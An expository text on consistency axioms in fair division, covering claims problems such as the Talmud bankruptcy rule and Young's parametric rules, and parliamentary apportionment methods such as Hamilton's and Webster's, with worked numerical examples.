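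In any model where reducing a problem in several steps gives the same result as reducing it in one, a similar argument shows that a bilaterally and conversely consistent solution is fully consistent. Suppose the solution picks an allocation for ten people and six of them leave. By bilateral consistency, it picks the part of the allocation that belongs to any two of the remaining four. By converse consistency, it then picks the part that belongs to all four. Driessen and Hu (2009) take up this connection in *A note on equivalence of consistency and bilateral consistency through converse consistency*.

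Converse consistency can also restrict what a solution does for pairs, even though the axiom's conclusion is about larger groups. Thomson considers anonymous, conversely consistent solutions that always pick efficient allocations meeting the equal-division lower bound. He proves that, when preferences are smooth and convex, such a solution can pick only equal-division Walrasian allocations for two people. The reason is easiest to see when preferences are strictly convex and both people hold some of every good. Suppose the solution picks an efficient allocation for persons 1 and 2 in which person 2's bundle is worth more than person 1's at the prices that support the allocation. Now add many copies of person 1, each with person 1's bundle.

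Any two copies of person 1 pass, because the solution must divide equally between two people with the same tastes. By anonymity, any copy of person 1 also passes when paired with person 2. Converse consistency then requires the solution to pick the whole allocation. But an equal share is now person 1's bundle plus a small step towards person 2's more valuable one. With enough copies, the step is so small that person 1 prefers the equal share to their own bundle, so the allocation violates the lower bound.

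### Lifting properties from pairs

The lemma compares two solutions, but economists often want to know whether bilateral consistency *lifts* a good property of a single solution from pairs to larger groups. The first section's argument for equal treatment of equals also works when preferences matter. When everyone else leaves, a bilaterally consistent solution lets two people with the same preferences keep their shares. If the solution treats equals equally in two-person problems, the two must consider these shares equally good.

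This proof doesn't use converse consistency, because equal treatment concerns only two people at a time. The equal-division lower bound depends on the whole group, so a consistent solution can meet it for two people but violate it for more. One example is the solution that consists of every allocation in which each pair, taken alone, meets the bound. It is consistent because every pair in a smaller group was already a pair in the larger one. But it includes the division of apples and pears above, in which the second person gets 2 of each when an equal share is 2⅔.

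For money claims, Hokari and Thomson worked out which of several standard properties are lifted. They refer to endowment monotonicity as resource monotonicity.

| Property | What it requires | Lifted? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | Equal claims receive equal awards | Yes |
| Endowment monotonicity | No award falls when there is more to divide | Yes |
| Composition down | If the endowment shrinks, using the earlier awards as claims gives the same result as using the original claims | Yes |
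| Composition up | If the endowment grows, paying the earlier awards and dividing the extra money by the remaining claims gives the same result as starting again | Yes |
| Continuity | Small changes in the problem do not make awards jump | With endowment monotonicity |
| Anonymity | Names do not matter | With endowment monotonicity |
| Self-duality | The rule divides what is available in the same way as what is missing | With endowment monotonicity |

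Consistency lifts endowment monotonicity from two-person problems to larger ones for much the same reason that a consistent extension is unique. Suppose a large group has more to divide, yet one person's award falls. Then somebody else's award must rise. By consistency, the two-person rule must produce both changes when it divides these two people's combined award. But if that combined award has not fallen, the rule could not have reduced the first person's share, and if it has fallen, the rule could not have increased the second person's.

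The last three properties also need endowment monotonicity because, if the two-person rule lacks it, several lists of awards for a larger group may pass the test for every pair. A rule can then choose among these lists based on the claimants' names, even if names don't matter when there are only two claimants. With endowment monotonicity, only one list passes. If the claimants swap names, the list with the names swapped still passes for every pair, so the rule must choose it. The same reasoning works for self-duality, with a list of losses in place of the swapped list, and for continuity, with the limit of a sequence of awards.

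Comparisons between rules can also be lifted. One division is at least as equal as another in the *Lorenz* sense if, for every number k, the k people who get the least under it have at least as much in total as the k people who get the least under the other. Suppose that two bilaterally consistent rules are endowment monotonic for pairs and never give the larger of two claimants less than the smaller. Thomson shows that if one of these rules is at least as equal as the other for two claimants, it is also at least as equal for any number.

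### Adjusting pairs in turn

Converse consistency suggests a way to find an allocation as well as check one. We start with any allocation, choose two people, and use the two-person rule to redivide their combined holdings. We then repeat this with other pairs until the rule would not change any pair's division.

Suppose the three colleagues, whose favourite amounts are 4, 5 and 1 hours, start with 4, 2 and 0. The uniform rule divides the first two colleagues' 6 hours into 3 and 3. The second and third then have 3 hours between them, which the rule divides into 2 and 1. The first and second now have 5 hours between them, so they get 2.5 each. The result is 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is the uniform allocation for all three, and applying the rule to any pair leaves it unchanged.

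The process doesn't always finish. If three people start with 6, 0 and 0, and each pair splits its combined amount equally when it meets, one round of meetings leaves them with 2.25, 1.5 and 2.25. Further rounds bring them arbitrarily close to 2 each but never exactly there, because repeatedly halving 6 and adding the pieces cannot produce a third of it.

For some two-person rules, the process cycles without end. Suppose three creditors claim 6 each, there is 6 to divide, and the rule always favours the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The first creditor starts with everything. The third then takes the 6 from the first, the second takes it from the third, and the first takes it back from the second. The process never stops because no division of the 6 agrees with the rule for all three pairs.

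The procedure can also stop too early. If pairs look only for gains from trade, the three people with the objects a, b and c never trade, although all of them could gain from a three-way exchange. Converse consistency fails here, and no order of meetings will help. Thomson reports that, in his 2010 study of the procedure, it converges in some models but not in others.

### An impossibility that travels upward without consistency

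A proof can also connect small groups with large ones without using consistency. For example, *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* proves by induction that efficiency, strategy-proofness and the equal-division lower bound are incompatible.

In the model, a group must divide all of a single divisible good among its members. The model assumes only that each person has a single favourite amount, so preferences need not be single-peaked. For example, a farmer may lose a subsidy if their use of irrigation water falls within a certain band. The farmer may then prefer both a little less and a little more water to an amount inside the band.

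With two people, deciding what the first gets also decides what the second gets, so choosing a division is like choosing one point on a line for both. A 1990 theorem by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg implies that any efficient and strategy-proof rule for making this choice makes one person a dictator, who always gets their favourite amount. The other person gets whatever is left, which they may like less than getting half. Therefore, no rule for two people can have all three properties.

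Next, suppose a rule for three farmers had all three properties, and there were 9 units of water. We fix the third farmer's preferences so that their favourite amount is 3 units. This is an equal share, so by the lower bound the rule must give them exactly 3, whatever the other two report. That always leaves 6 units for the other two, and we can treat the rule's choices for them as a two-person rule.

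This two-person rule inherits all three properties. It is efficient, because any improvement for the two farmers would also have been an improvement for the three. It is strategy-proof, because a lie that helped a farmer under the two-person rule would also have helped under the three-person rule. It meets the lower bound, because 6 split equally between two people is still 3 each. But no two-person rule has all three properties, so the three-person rule cannot exist. The same argument then rules out a four-person rule, and so on for larger groups.

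The lower bound is not consistent, so the proof adds a person who wants exactly an equal share, which keeps an equal share the same when that person leaves. The proof also derives the rule for the smaller group from the rule for the larger one, so it needs no assumption about how separate rules for different group sizes are related.

The theorem depends on which preferences are possible. If they are all single-peaked, the uniform rule has all three properties for any number of people, and the argument fails at the first step. The theorem holds if, for any two amounts, some possible preference ranks one of them at the top and the other at the bottom, so it doesn't need every preference with a single favourite amount to be possible.

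The step from two people to three also requires the lower bound. Without the bound, a third person's share can vary with what the other two report, even if the third person's preferences stay fixed. The other two then have no fixed amount to divide, so the same construction does not produce a two-person rule. It therefore cannot extend the paper's dictatorship theorem for two people, which does not assume the bound.

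## Claims on a limited sum: when a two-person rule fixes the rest

A man dies and leaves 200 to three widows, whose marriage contracts entitle them to 100, 200 and 300. Each widow's share varies widely across the usual rules. In the table, c is a person's claim and λ is a number, the same for everyone, chosen so that the awards add up to the endowment, here 200.

| Rule | Each person's award | Claim 100 | Claim 200 | Claim 300 |
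|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λc | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Constrained equal awards | c or λ, whichever is smaller | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Constrained equal losses | c − λ, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | Equal awards up to half of each claim, then equal losses | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Random arrival | Average over all orders of arrival | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The Talmud rule starts from half of each claim, here 50, 100 and 150. If the endowment is no more than the sum of these half-claims, the rule divides it by constrained equal awards, using the half-claims as the claims. If the endowment is larger, everyone receives half their claim, and constrained equal losses divides the rest, using the remaining halves as the claims.

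O'Neill proposed the random arrival rule in 1982. People arrive one at a time and take their full claim, or whatever remains if that is less, and each person's award is the average over all possible orders. The first widow takes 100 in the two orders out of six in which she comes first. In the other four, whoever comes first takes the whole 200 and she gets nothing, so her average is 33.3.

For two claimants, the random arrival rule is the same as concede-and-divide. Money that only one claims goes to that person in either order of arrival. Money that both claim goes to whoever comes first, so each gets half of it on average. The Talmud rule also agrees with concede-and-divide for two claimants, so it matches random arrival for every pair, but the two rules divide the money differently among the three widows.

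### The pairs behind the Talmud rule

Under the Talmud rule, the first two widows get 50 and 75, or 125 together. If they divide this by concede-and-divide, the first claims only 100 and so concedes 25. They split the other 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75 again. Under random arrival, the same two widows get 116.7 together. If they divide this the same way, the first concedes 16.7 and they split the other 100 equally. This gives them 50 and 66.7, whereas random arrival gave them 33.3 and 83.3.

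| Pair of claims | Talmud awards | Concede-and-divide on their sum | Random arrival awards | Concede-and-divide on their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 50 and 75 | 50 and 75 | 33.3 and 83.3 | 50 and 66.7 |
| 100 and 300 | 50 and 75 | 50 and 75 | 33.3 and 83.3 | 50 and 66.7 |
| 200 and 300 | 75 and 75 | 75 and 75 | 83.3 and 83.3 | 83.3 and 83.3 |

Random arrival fails for two of the three pairs, so it is not consistent.

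The division into 50, 75 and 75 comes from a ruling attributed to Rabbi Nathan in the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud. For the same three claims, the ruling divides an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to the claims, into 50, 100 and 150. A textbook chapter, *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, recounts how this combination puzzled commentators for centuries. Some suspected that the text had left out special circumstances, and one suspected a spelling mistake. Another, Hai Gaon, thought the ruling might be related to a different passage, in which two people hold a garment. The one who claims all of it gets three quarters and the one who claims half gets one quarter, as under concede-and-divide. Hai Gaon did not explain the connection and later withdrew the suggestion.

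Aumann and Maschler translated the three estates into cooperative games and found that the nucleolus, a close relative of the prenucleolus, gave exactly Rabbi Nathan's numbers. David Schmeidler had introduced the nucleolus in 1969, so it could hardly explain how anyone reached those numbers in antiquity. The clue to an explanation was A. I. Sobolev's 1975 list of axioms for the nucleolus, which included consistency.

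In *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (1985), Aumann and Maschler proved that for any claims and any endowment, there is exactly one division in which every pair splits its combined award by concede-and-divide. The Talmud rule gives this division, which is also the nucleolus of the corresponding game.

They also showed how to reach it through a series of two-sided disputes. The smallest claimant first faces all the others as if they were one person. With an estate of 200, the first widow claims 100 against a combined claim of 500. She concedes 100 and gets half of the remaining 100, or 50. The other two then divide 150 equally, since each claims all of it. With an estate of 100, the same step would give her 50 and leave only 25 for each of the others, whose claims are larger. The procedure avoids this by dividing that estate equally among all three.

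### Why there is at most one extension

The uniqueness part of Aumann and Maschler's theorem holds for every endowment monotonic two-person rule. As the first section showed, at most one list of awards with a given total can agree with such a rule for every pair, so the rule has at most one consistent extension. The proof takes two different lists with the same total and compares a person who gets more in the second list with one who gets less. It works even if the rule treats people differently or uses different principles for different pairs.

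The proof also shows how to find two people whose shares violate the two-person rule. The textbook chapter considers a proposal to divide the 200 into 40, 60 and 100. Compared with the Talmud division, the third widow has gained and the first has lost. Together they have 140, which concede-and-divide would split into 50 and 90, so the third widow would owe the first 10. Dagan, Serrano and Volij (1997), in *A Noncooperative View of Consistent Bankruptcy Rules*, prove that whenever one person has less than the consistent rule would give them and another has more, the two-person rule would move money from the second to the first.

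Without endowment monotonicity, more than one division can agree with the two-person rule for every pair. Suppose three people claim 3, 2 and 2, and there is 4 to divide. The two-person rule splits money equally between equal claims. Between claims of 3 and 2, it divides a total of 2 as (0, 2) and a total of 3 as (2, 1). Both (2, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) then agree with the rule for every pair.

Such a rule is odd, since the smaller claimant gets less when there is more money. Peyton Young proved in 1987 that every consistent and continuous rule that treats equals equally is endowment monotonic, so there is no need to assume monotonicity separately.

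Uniqueness can also make a division easier to check. Dagan and colleagues show that if the two-person rule always gives the larger claimant at least half of any extra money, comparing everyone with one person who has the largest claim is enough. Comparing everyone with the smallest claimant may not be. For example, under constrained equal awards, claims of 10, 100 and 100 on a sum of 100 lead to awards of 10, 45 and 45. But a division into 10, 10 and 80 also passes if the others are compared only with the first person, who receives the full 10 in both comparisons.

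### Two-person rules that cannot extend

Uniqueness does not guarantee that an extension exists. The cyclic priorities in the previous section have no extension, even though the rule for each pair is endowment monotonic. Suppose three people claim 1 each and have 1 to divide. The first has priority over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

If the second person received anything, the first would have to receive a full 1, because the first has priority. That would use up the endowment, so the second must receive nothing. The same reasoning applies to the third person, who comes after the second, and to the first, who comes after the third. Every share must therefore be zero, although there is 1 to divide. A larger endowment also leads to a contradiction unless it covers all the claims, because if anyone receives something, the person before them must receive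 a full 1, and so must the person before that, so all three must receive 1.

In a separate 1997 article, Dagan and Volij connect the existence of a consistent extension to a condition on comparisons between claimants. At a given division, one claimant is *ahead* of another if the first has more than the two-person rule would give them from the pair's combined awards. The condition, *quasi-transitivity*, requires that if one claimant is ahead of a second, and the second is ahead of a third, then the first is ahead of the third.

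The cyclic priorities violate it at an equal division. The second person is ahead of the first, because the first should have all the money the two of them hold. For the same reason, the third is ahead of the second and the first is ahead of the third.

For an endowment monotonic two-person rule, a cycle like this always rules out a consistent extension. If there were one, we could compare its awards with the division at which the cycle occurs. Whenever one person is ahead of another in that division, the uniqueness argument shows that either the first has more than under the extension or the second has less. Applied to each pair in the cycle, this means that all three people have more than under the extension or all three have less. Both are impossible, because the two divisions have the same total.

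Such cycles can also arise without favouritism. Some economists think that nobody should be able to claim more than there is, so one could reduce any claim larger than the endowment to the endowment, then divide in proportion to the reduced claims. This rule is reasonable for two people, but Dagan and Volij proved that it has no consistent extension.

The failure is easy to find with a geometric method that Thomson develops in *On the Existence of Consistent Rules to Adjudicate Conflicting Claims* as a general test for whether a two-person rule has a consistent extension. If one fixes three people's claims and lets the endowment grow from zero until it covers them all, the three awards trace a curve in three-dimensional space. Each pair's awards are the projection of this curve onto one of the three coordinate planes. Under a consistent rule, each projection must be the curve that the two-person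 rule gives for that pair. One can therefore try to reconstruct the curve from two projections and then check the third.

For example, suppose that the claims are 3, 6 and 9 and that there is 10 to divide. If the first person gets 2, the other two awards follow from the pairs that include this person:

- The first and second must have 6 together. The rule leaves their claims at 3 and 6, so they get 2 and 4.
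- The first and third must also have 6 together. The rule cuts the third claim from 9 to 6, so they also get 2 and 4.

This gives the list 2, 4 and 4, which adds up to 10. No other list can work, because changing the first person's share would require changing both of the others in the same direction, and the total would no longer be 10. But the second and third people have 8 together, so the rule cuts the claim of 9 to 8 and divides in the ratio of 6 to 8. That would give them about 3.4 and 4.6 instead of 4 each, so no consistent extension exists.

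There is also a cycle at the nearby values 2, 3.9 and 4.1, where the first person is slightly ahead of the second, the second is ahead of the third, and the third is slightly ahead of the first.

Two shadows don't determine the curve if the first person's award stays constant while the other two awards rise. They don't show how those increases go together, so reconstructing the curve also requires the third shadow. *A Characterization of a Family of Rules* (Thomson, 2006) explains how to handle such cases. It also uses the method to prove that, in a large family of two-person rules, strict priorities extend consistently only if they come from a single ranking of everyone.

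### Compromises between rules

The method also helps identify which compromises between familiar rules extend to larger groups. As the first section reported, averages of equal awards and equal losses do not, unless the same rule always gets all the weight. The Talmud rule instead combines the two ideas in sequence, and it is consistent. In 2006, Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar replaced its switch at half of each claim with a switch at any fixed fraction. If the fraction is a quarter, the three widows first get 25, 50 and 75. Their remaining claims are 75, 150 and 225, and constrained equal losses gives the other 50 to the third widow, so the awards are 25, 50 and 125. These rules are consistent for every fraction, and range from constrained equal losses at zero to constrained equal awards at one.

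One can also divide money equally at first and then in proportion to what people are still owed. According to Thomson, a two-person rule of this kind extends consistently only if every pair switches at the same award per person, or once the smaller claim is fully paid, if that happens first. If the switch comes at 30, for example, each widow first gets 30. The other 110 goes to them in proportion to their remaining claims of 70, 170 and 270, which brings the awards to about 45.1, 66.7 and 88.2. A rule that switched at, say, a tenth of the pair's total claims would not extend consistently, because that amount would differ between pairs.

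Any two-person rule can be extended if we give up consistency. Marieke Quant and Peter Borm studied a version of Aumann and Maschler's procedure in which each claimant in turn faces all the others as one composite claimant, and the final awards are the average of the results. If the widows divide 120 this way, using concede-and-divide for each dispute, they get about 36.7, 41.7 and 41.7, whereas the Talmud rule gives them 40 each.

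### Young's theorem

Young's central result, also from 1987, describes every continuous and consistent rule that treats equals equally. Each one has a formula of the form

x = f(c, λ),

where x is a person's award, c is their claim, and λ is the same for everyone. The function f must be continuous. As λ rises from its lowest to its highest value, f(c, λ) never falls, and it goes from 0 to c. To divide an endowment, one raises λ until the awards add up to it. The rules that work like this are the *parametric rules*.

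For the proportional rule, f(c, λ) is λc, with λ between 0 and 1. A less familiar example is

f(c, λ) = cλ / (c + λ),

with λ running from zero to infinity. Suppose the claims are 20, 30 and 60, and there is 65 to divide. The right value of λ is 60, which gives awards of 15, 20 and 30. The rule equalises a measure of sacrifice, the difference between 1/x and 1/c, which is 1/60 for all three people. If the third person leaves with 30, the other two have 35, and λ = 60 still gives them 15 and 20.

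The same reasoning shows that every parametric rule is consistent, because the old value of λ still divides what remains. The surprising part of Young's theorem is the converse, that every consistent rule is parametric if it is continuous and treats equals equally.

This also provides a test of whether a two-person rule has a consistent extension. Suppose the rule is continuous and endowment monotonic, and treats equals equally. Any consistent extension also has these three properties, so it must be parametric. A consistent extension therefore exists only if some f describes the two-person rule, and the same f then gives the extension.

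Marek Kaminski represented these formulas with vessels of liquid. For the Talmud rule, each creditor has a vessel with two chambers, each holding half of the claim, joined by a narrow neck. All the vessels are equally tall, so smaller claims have longer necks. Pipes connect the vessels, so the endowment, poured in as a liquid, settles at the same level in all of them. This level is λ, and the amount in each vessel is that creditor's award. Closing the pipes to some of the vessels doesn't change the level in the others, which is what consistency requires.

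A rule should sometimes treat equal claims unequally, since one creditor may have a legal priority or a greater need. Such a rule can give each person their own function f while keeping λ common to everyone. Stovall characterizes these asymmetric parametric rules, which include strict priority. Under strict priority, the first person's award can rise from zero to their full claim as λ goes from 0 to 1, the second person's as λ goes from 1 to 2, and so on. The cyclic priorities have no such formula, because the third person's interval of λ would have to come after the second's and also before the first's.

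### Claims with a history

Kaminski later generalised Young's theorem by letting f depend on a person's "type", which may contain more information than a claim; past losses could be part of it. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues study people who share money repeatedly and may have received less than they claimed in the past. Their method adds each person's past losses to their present claim and applies an ordinary rule to these adjusted claims. If this gives somebody more than their present claim, the method cuts that award to the claim and tops up the others by equal amounts.

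They show that the resulting rule can be inconsistent even if the ordinary rule is proportional. In their example, four people with present claims of 2, 4, 8 and 6 have 9 to divide. Past losses raise the claims to 12, 9, 12 and 8. Proportional division would give the first person about 2.63, or 0.63 more than their present claim. The method divides this excess equally among the other three, so the awards are about 2, 2.19, 2.85 and 1.97. If the fourth person leaves with 1.97 and the others divide the rest by the same method, the second person's award rises to about 2.20 and the third's falls to about 2.84.

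The equal top-ups cause the problem, and the two-person version of the method shows how to avoid it. With two people, any excess goes to the other person, so the method divides in proportion to adjusted claims until somebody reaches their present claim. Each person therefore gets the smaller of c and λa, where c is their present claim and a is their adjusted claim. The same formula gives a consistent rule for any number of people, and by the uniqueness argument it is the only consistent extension of the two-person method. In the example it gives about 2, 2.17, 2.90 and 1.93, because it also divides the excess in proportion to adjusted claims.

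### Changing the endowment in steps

Young's theorem leaves a wide choice of functions f. One way to narrow it is to impose composition down and composition up. These axioms require that, if the liquidator has misjudged the endowment, revising the awards in steps give the same result as dividing the correct endowment from the start.

The rule with f(c, λ) = cλ / (c + λ) satisfies composition down but not composition up. Suppose two people claim 30 and 60, and the liquidator first divides 50, giving them 20 and 30. The liquidator then finds another 22.5. Dividing it by their remaining claims of 10 and 30 adds 7.5 and 15, for totals of 27.5 and 45. Dividing the full 72.5 at once would have given them about 26.2 and 46.3.

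Hervé Moulin proved in 2000 that the proportional, constrained equal awards and constrained equal losses rules are the only consistent rules that satisfy both composition axioms, treat equals equally and are *homogeneous*. A rule is homogeneous if doubling all claims and the endowment also doubles all awards. Moulin left open which rules meet the other conditions without homogeneity, and in 2006 Christopher Chambers conjectured that only the same three do.

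Christoph Schlegel's *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, from December 2026, settles the question and refutes the conjecture, with proof ideas that came from AI models. It shows that dropping homogeneity adds a continuous family of rules, one for each nonzero number θ. The formula for the awards is

e^(θx) − 1 = λ(e^(θc) − 1),

with λ between 0 and 1. As θ approaches zero, the awards become proportional. Very negative values bring them close to constrained equal awards, and very large positive values bring them close to constrained equal losses. A higher θ always makes the awards less equal in the Lorenz sense.

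These rules treat small and large sums differently. If θ is the natural logarithm of 2, the formula becomes 2^x − 1 = λ(2^c − 1). With claims of 1 and 2 on a sum of 1.5, the awards are about 0.44 and 1.06, close to the proportional split of 0.5 and 1. With claims of 10 and 20 on a sum of 15, they are about 2.6 and 12.4, close to the equal-loss split of 2.5 and 12.5. Schlegel argues that such differences can be useful in taxation, where most actual schedules are not homogeneous. He encountered the problem on a futures exchange, which has to reduce traders' profitable positions when other traders cannot cover their losses.

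The theorem also covers rules that treat equal claims differently. Under these rules, everyone belongs to a priority class, and a lower class gets nothing until all higher classes have their full claims. Within a class of three or more people, the rule must be one of three kinds: a weighted version of constrained equal awards, a weighted version of constrained equal losses, or the new formula, in which each person may have their own θ. A class of two has many more options, because bilateral consistency doesn't restrict how two people on their own divide a sum.

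A two-person rule that satisfies both composition axioms therefore always extends to a third person if that person is paid only after the first two have received their full claims. If the third person must be in the same priority class as the first two, most of these rules do not extend.

Thomson's 2006 proof of Moulin's theorem relies on homogeneity, which makes each pair's curve consist of straight segments with at most one kink. Combining two such curves can produce a third with two kinks, which rules out the extension. The curves of the new rules are smooth, so Schlegel instead compares how a rule divides gains with how it divides losses, and shows that both can follow a formula with a common λ only if f has the exponential form.

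### A bargaining game with a two-person court

Dagan, Serrano and Volij give a strategic version of the uniqueness theorem. In their game, a creditor with the largest claim administers the estate and proposes a division. The other creditors respond one after another, and each either accepts the proposed share or goes to court with the administrator. The court adds the refused share to what the administrator currently holds and divides the sum between the two by a fixed two-person rule.

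Suppose the third widow administers the 200 and the court uses concede-and-divide. She proposes 40 for the first widow, 60 for the second and 100 for herself. The first widow refuses, so the court divides their combined 140, giving the first widow 50 and the administrator 90. The second widow then refuses her 60, and the court divides the 150 she and the administrator now hold into 75 each. The awards are 50, 75 and 75, as under the Talmud rule. If the second widow had responded first, the administrator would have received only 70.

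The general theorem requires the two-person rule to be endowment monotonic, have a consistent extension, and give the larger claimant at least half of any extra money. Every Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, then leads to the awards of the consistent extension. The administrator can secure their own award under that extension by proposing its awards for everyone, since the court would confirm them in every dispute. If the administrator ended up with more, some other creditor would get less than the extension gives, and by the uniqueness argument the court would side with that creditor.

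The administrator's claim matters because a small creditor's award may not depend on how the others split the rest. Under constrained equal awards with claims of 10, 100 and 100 on an endowment of 100, an administrator with the claim of 10 gets 10 in any case. The other two can then get 45 each, 10 and 80, or any split in between. If every positive award rises strictly with the endowment, as under the proportional rule, any creditor with a positive claim can be the administrator, provided that everyone responds optimally off the equilibrium path.

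Two creditors can sometimes gain at another's expense, but only by a plan that one of them would want to abandon. Suppose three people claim 100 each and have 99 to divide, so the consistent awards are 33 each. The administrator could propose 0 for herself, 1 for the second creditor and 98 for the third, having agreed with the third that he will refuse. The court would then split the 98 equally between the two of them, giving each 49. But once she has made the proposal, the third creditor does better by accepting the 98.

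## Seats in a parliament: from two states to many

Unlike a payment to a creditor, a state's share of the seats in a parliament must be a whole number. *Apportionment* is the division of a fixed number of identical, indivisible seats among states in proportion to their populations, or among parties in proportion to their votes. A state's *quota* is its exact proportional share, which is usually not a whole number (3.4 seats, for example).

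Suppose three states have populations of 145, 340 and 515, and there are 10 seats. The quotas are 1.45, 3.40 and 5.15. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 1, 3 and 5, which leaves one seat unassigned.

Young (2004), in *Fairness in Apportionment*, describes two famous ways to deal with this. *Hamilton's method*, named after the first US Treasury secretary, gives each state the whole-number part of its quota, then hands out the remaining seats in order of the largest fractions. Here the spare seat goes to the first state, whose fraction is 0.45, so the states get 2, 3 and 5. *Webster's method*, which Senator Daniel Webster proposed in the 1830s, divides every population by a common divisor and rounds the results to the nearest whole number, adjusting the divisor until the total is right. A divisor of 100 gives only 9 seats, but 97 gives 1.49, 3.51 and 5.31, so the states get 1,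 4 and 5.

Two states of equal size can share three seats as 2 and 1 or as 1 and 2, and neither division is better. A *method* in this field may therefore pick several apportionments for one problem, as the solutions in earlier sections could.

### Coherence and the new states paradox

Consistency is called *coherence* here, and its definition adds a clause about ties. If some of the states pool their seats and the method would also accept a different division of those seats among them, then substituting that division into the full apportionment must give an apportionment the method accepts for all the states.

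Hamilton's method is not coherent. In the example, it gives the first two states 2 and 3 seats, but when they divide these 5 seats alone, their quotas are 1.49 and 3.51, and the method gives them 1 and 4. Webster's method gives them 1 and 4 in both cases. It is coherent because the same divisor still works when some states leave, just as the common λ does in a parametric rule.

The same example in reverse illustrates the *new states paradox*. Two states form a union with 5 seats and divide them 1 and 4. A third state joins, and the parliament adds 5 seats for it. Hamilton's method gives the third state those 5 seats but also moves a seat from the second state to the first. When Oklahoma joined the United States in 1907, the House of Representatives grew from 386 seats to 391 to make room for its five. Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from New York to Maine, but Congress had effectively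 abandoned the method after 1901.

It did so because of another defect, the *Alabama paradox*, in which a state loses a seat because the parliament grows. With 11 seats instead of 10, the quotas in the example are 1.595, 3.74 and 5.665. The two spare seats now go to the second and third states, so the first state drops from 2 seats to 1. The chief clerk of the Census Office noticed the problem after the 1880 census, when Alabama was due 8 seats in a House of 299 but only 7 in a House of 300.

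Balinski and Young (1980) prove in *The Theory of Apportionment* that coherence rules out the Alabama paradox for any anonymous method under which two equally large states never differ by more than one seat, although coherence does not directly restrict what happens when seats are added for the same states.

### From two-state rounding to Webster's method

With two states, rounding each quota to the nearest whole number always gives the right total number of seats. The quotas' fractional parts add up to 1 unless both are zero, so if one is below a half, the other is above it. Hamilton's and Webster's methods therefore agree for two states and differ only for larger groups, as the random arrival and Talmud rules do for money claims. Only one rule in each pair is consistent.

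Webster's method is the only coherent method that rounds to the nearest whole number for two states. In Balinski and Young's version of the theorem, it is the only coherent and anonymous method that is *near quota*, meaning that moving a seat from one state to another never brings both closer to their quotas. For two states, this condition is the same as ordinary rounding. In *Apportionment*, Balinski later stated the result directly in terms of pairs.

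The proof starts like the uniqueness argument for money claims. If a coherent method and Webster's method pick different apportionments, there are two states whose seats follow ordinary rounding in both, but one state has more seats in the first apportionment than in the second, and the other has fewer. This was impossible with money, but it can happen with seats if the pair has the same total in both apportionments and there is a tie. By the tie clause, one can then replace the pair's division in one apportionment with its division in the other. This brings the two apportionments closer together, and repeating the step makes them identical.

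Two-state rounding ignores the states' names and depends only on the proportions of their populations, so Balinski's version doesn't need to assume these properties separately. It does need the two-state rule to cover every pair of populations and every number of seats. It also needs the tie clause, because without it a method could pick only some of Webster's tied apportionments.

If the two-state rule is left open, coherence allows many methods. Balinski and Young show what remains under four further conditions:

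- The method is anonymous.
- Multiplying all populations by the same number changes nothing.
- If all quotas are whole numbers, the states get exactly those numbers.
- A larger state never gets fewer seats than a smaller one.

The coherent methods that satisfy these conditions are the *divisor methods*, which work like Webster's but may round at a different point. *The whole and its parts* (Palomares, Pukelsheim and Ramírez, 2016) gives a new proof of this coherence theorem. The table applies four divisor methods to the example.

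| Method | How it rounds | A divisor that works | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Down | 85.5 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Webster | To the nearest whole number | 97 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Hill | Up from the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers | 100 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Adams | Up | 115 | 2, 3, 5 |

A coherent method can also produce Hamilton's allocation of 2, 3 and 5 seats. Hill's method, which the United States has used since 1941, is coherent and gives the same allocation here, and it still gives the first two states 2 and 3 seats when they divide 5 alone.

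The choice among these methods therefore depends on how two states should share seats. Young argues for ordinary rounding mainly because it favours neither large nor small states. Jefferson's method, which the United States used first, gave New York 128 seats over five censuses, when the state's quotas added up to about 123.6. Delaware got 6 seats, when its quotas added up to about 8.5.

### Where Webster's method leaves the quota

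A method *stays within the quota* if every state gets its quota rounded either up or down. Hamilton's method always does this. Webster's does so for two or three states, but not always for four.

Suppose the populations are 52, 6, 6 and 6, and there are 7 seats. The quotas are 5.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Rounding each to the nearest whole number would give 8 seats, so the divisor has to rise above 10. At 11.8, the large state's quotient is 4.41 and the others' are 0.51, so the large state gets 4 seats, although its quota is more than 5, and the others get 1 each. Balinski and Young defend such outcomes by arguing that losing a seat would reduce a small state's seats per inhabitant far more than it reduces the large state's.

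This cannot happen with three states. If one state were at least a full seat below its quota, the other two would together be at least a full seat above theirs, so one of them would have at least half a seat too many. Moving a seat from that state to the first would bring the first closer to its quota without taking the other further from its own, and Webster's method never produces an allocation where such a move is possible. With four states, the excess can be spread over three of them, as in the example, where each small state has only 0.4 of a seat too many.

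Staying within the quota is therefore a property that coherence does not lift, even from groups of three to groups of four.

### Three states are safe, four are not

Hamilton's method can also move a seat from a growing state to a shrinking one. According to Young, if Congress had used it in 1960 and again in 1961, North Dakota would have gained a seat at Pennsylvania's expense, although North Dakota was the only state losing people. Pennsylvania was growing more slowly than the country, so its quota fell from 27.576 to 27.350. North Dakota's quota fell only from 1.541 to 1.519, which left it with the larger fractional part.

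A method that avoids this is called *population monotone*. In the first section, that term concerned the number of participants, but in apportionment "population" means a state's inhabitants, and the list of states stays the same. If one state's population has not fallen and another's has not risen, the first must not lose seats while the second gains them, even if the total number of seats changes.

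Webster's method meets this requirement if it always breaks ties in the same order. A state whose population has not fallen can lose a seat only if the divisor rises, and when the divisor rises, only a state that has grown can gain a seat. Webster's method also stays within the quota for three states, so the two requirements are compatible for up to three states.

In August, Varshney (2026) proved that they are incompatible for four states, using ChatGPT for the proofs and the writing. Checking every possible problem with two or three states would not have revealed the conflict.

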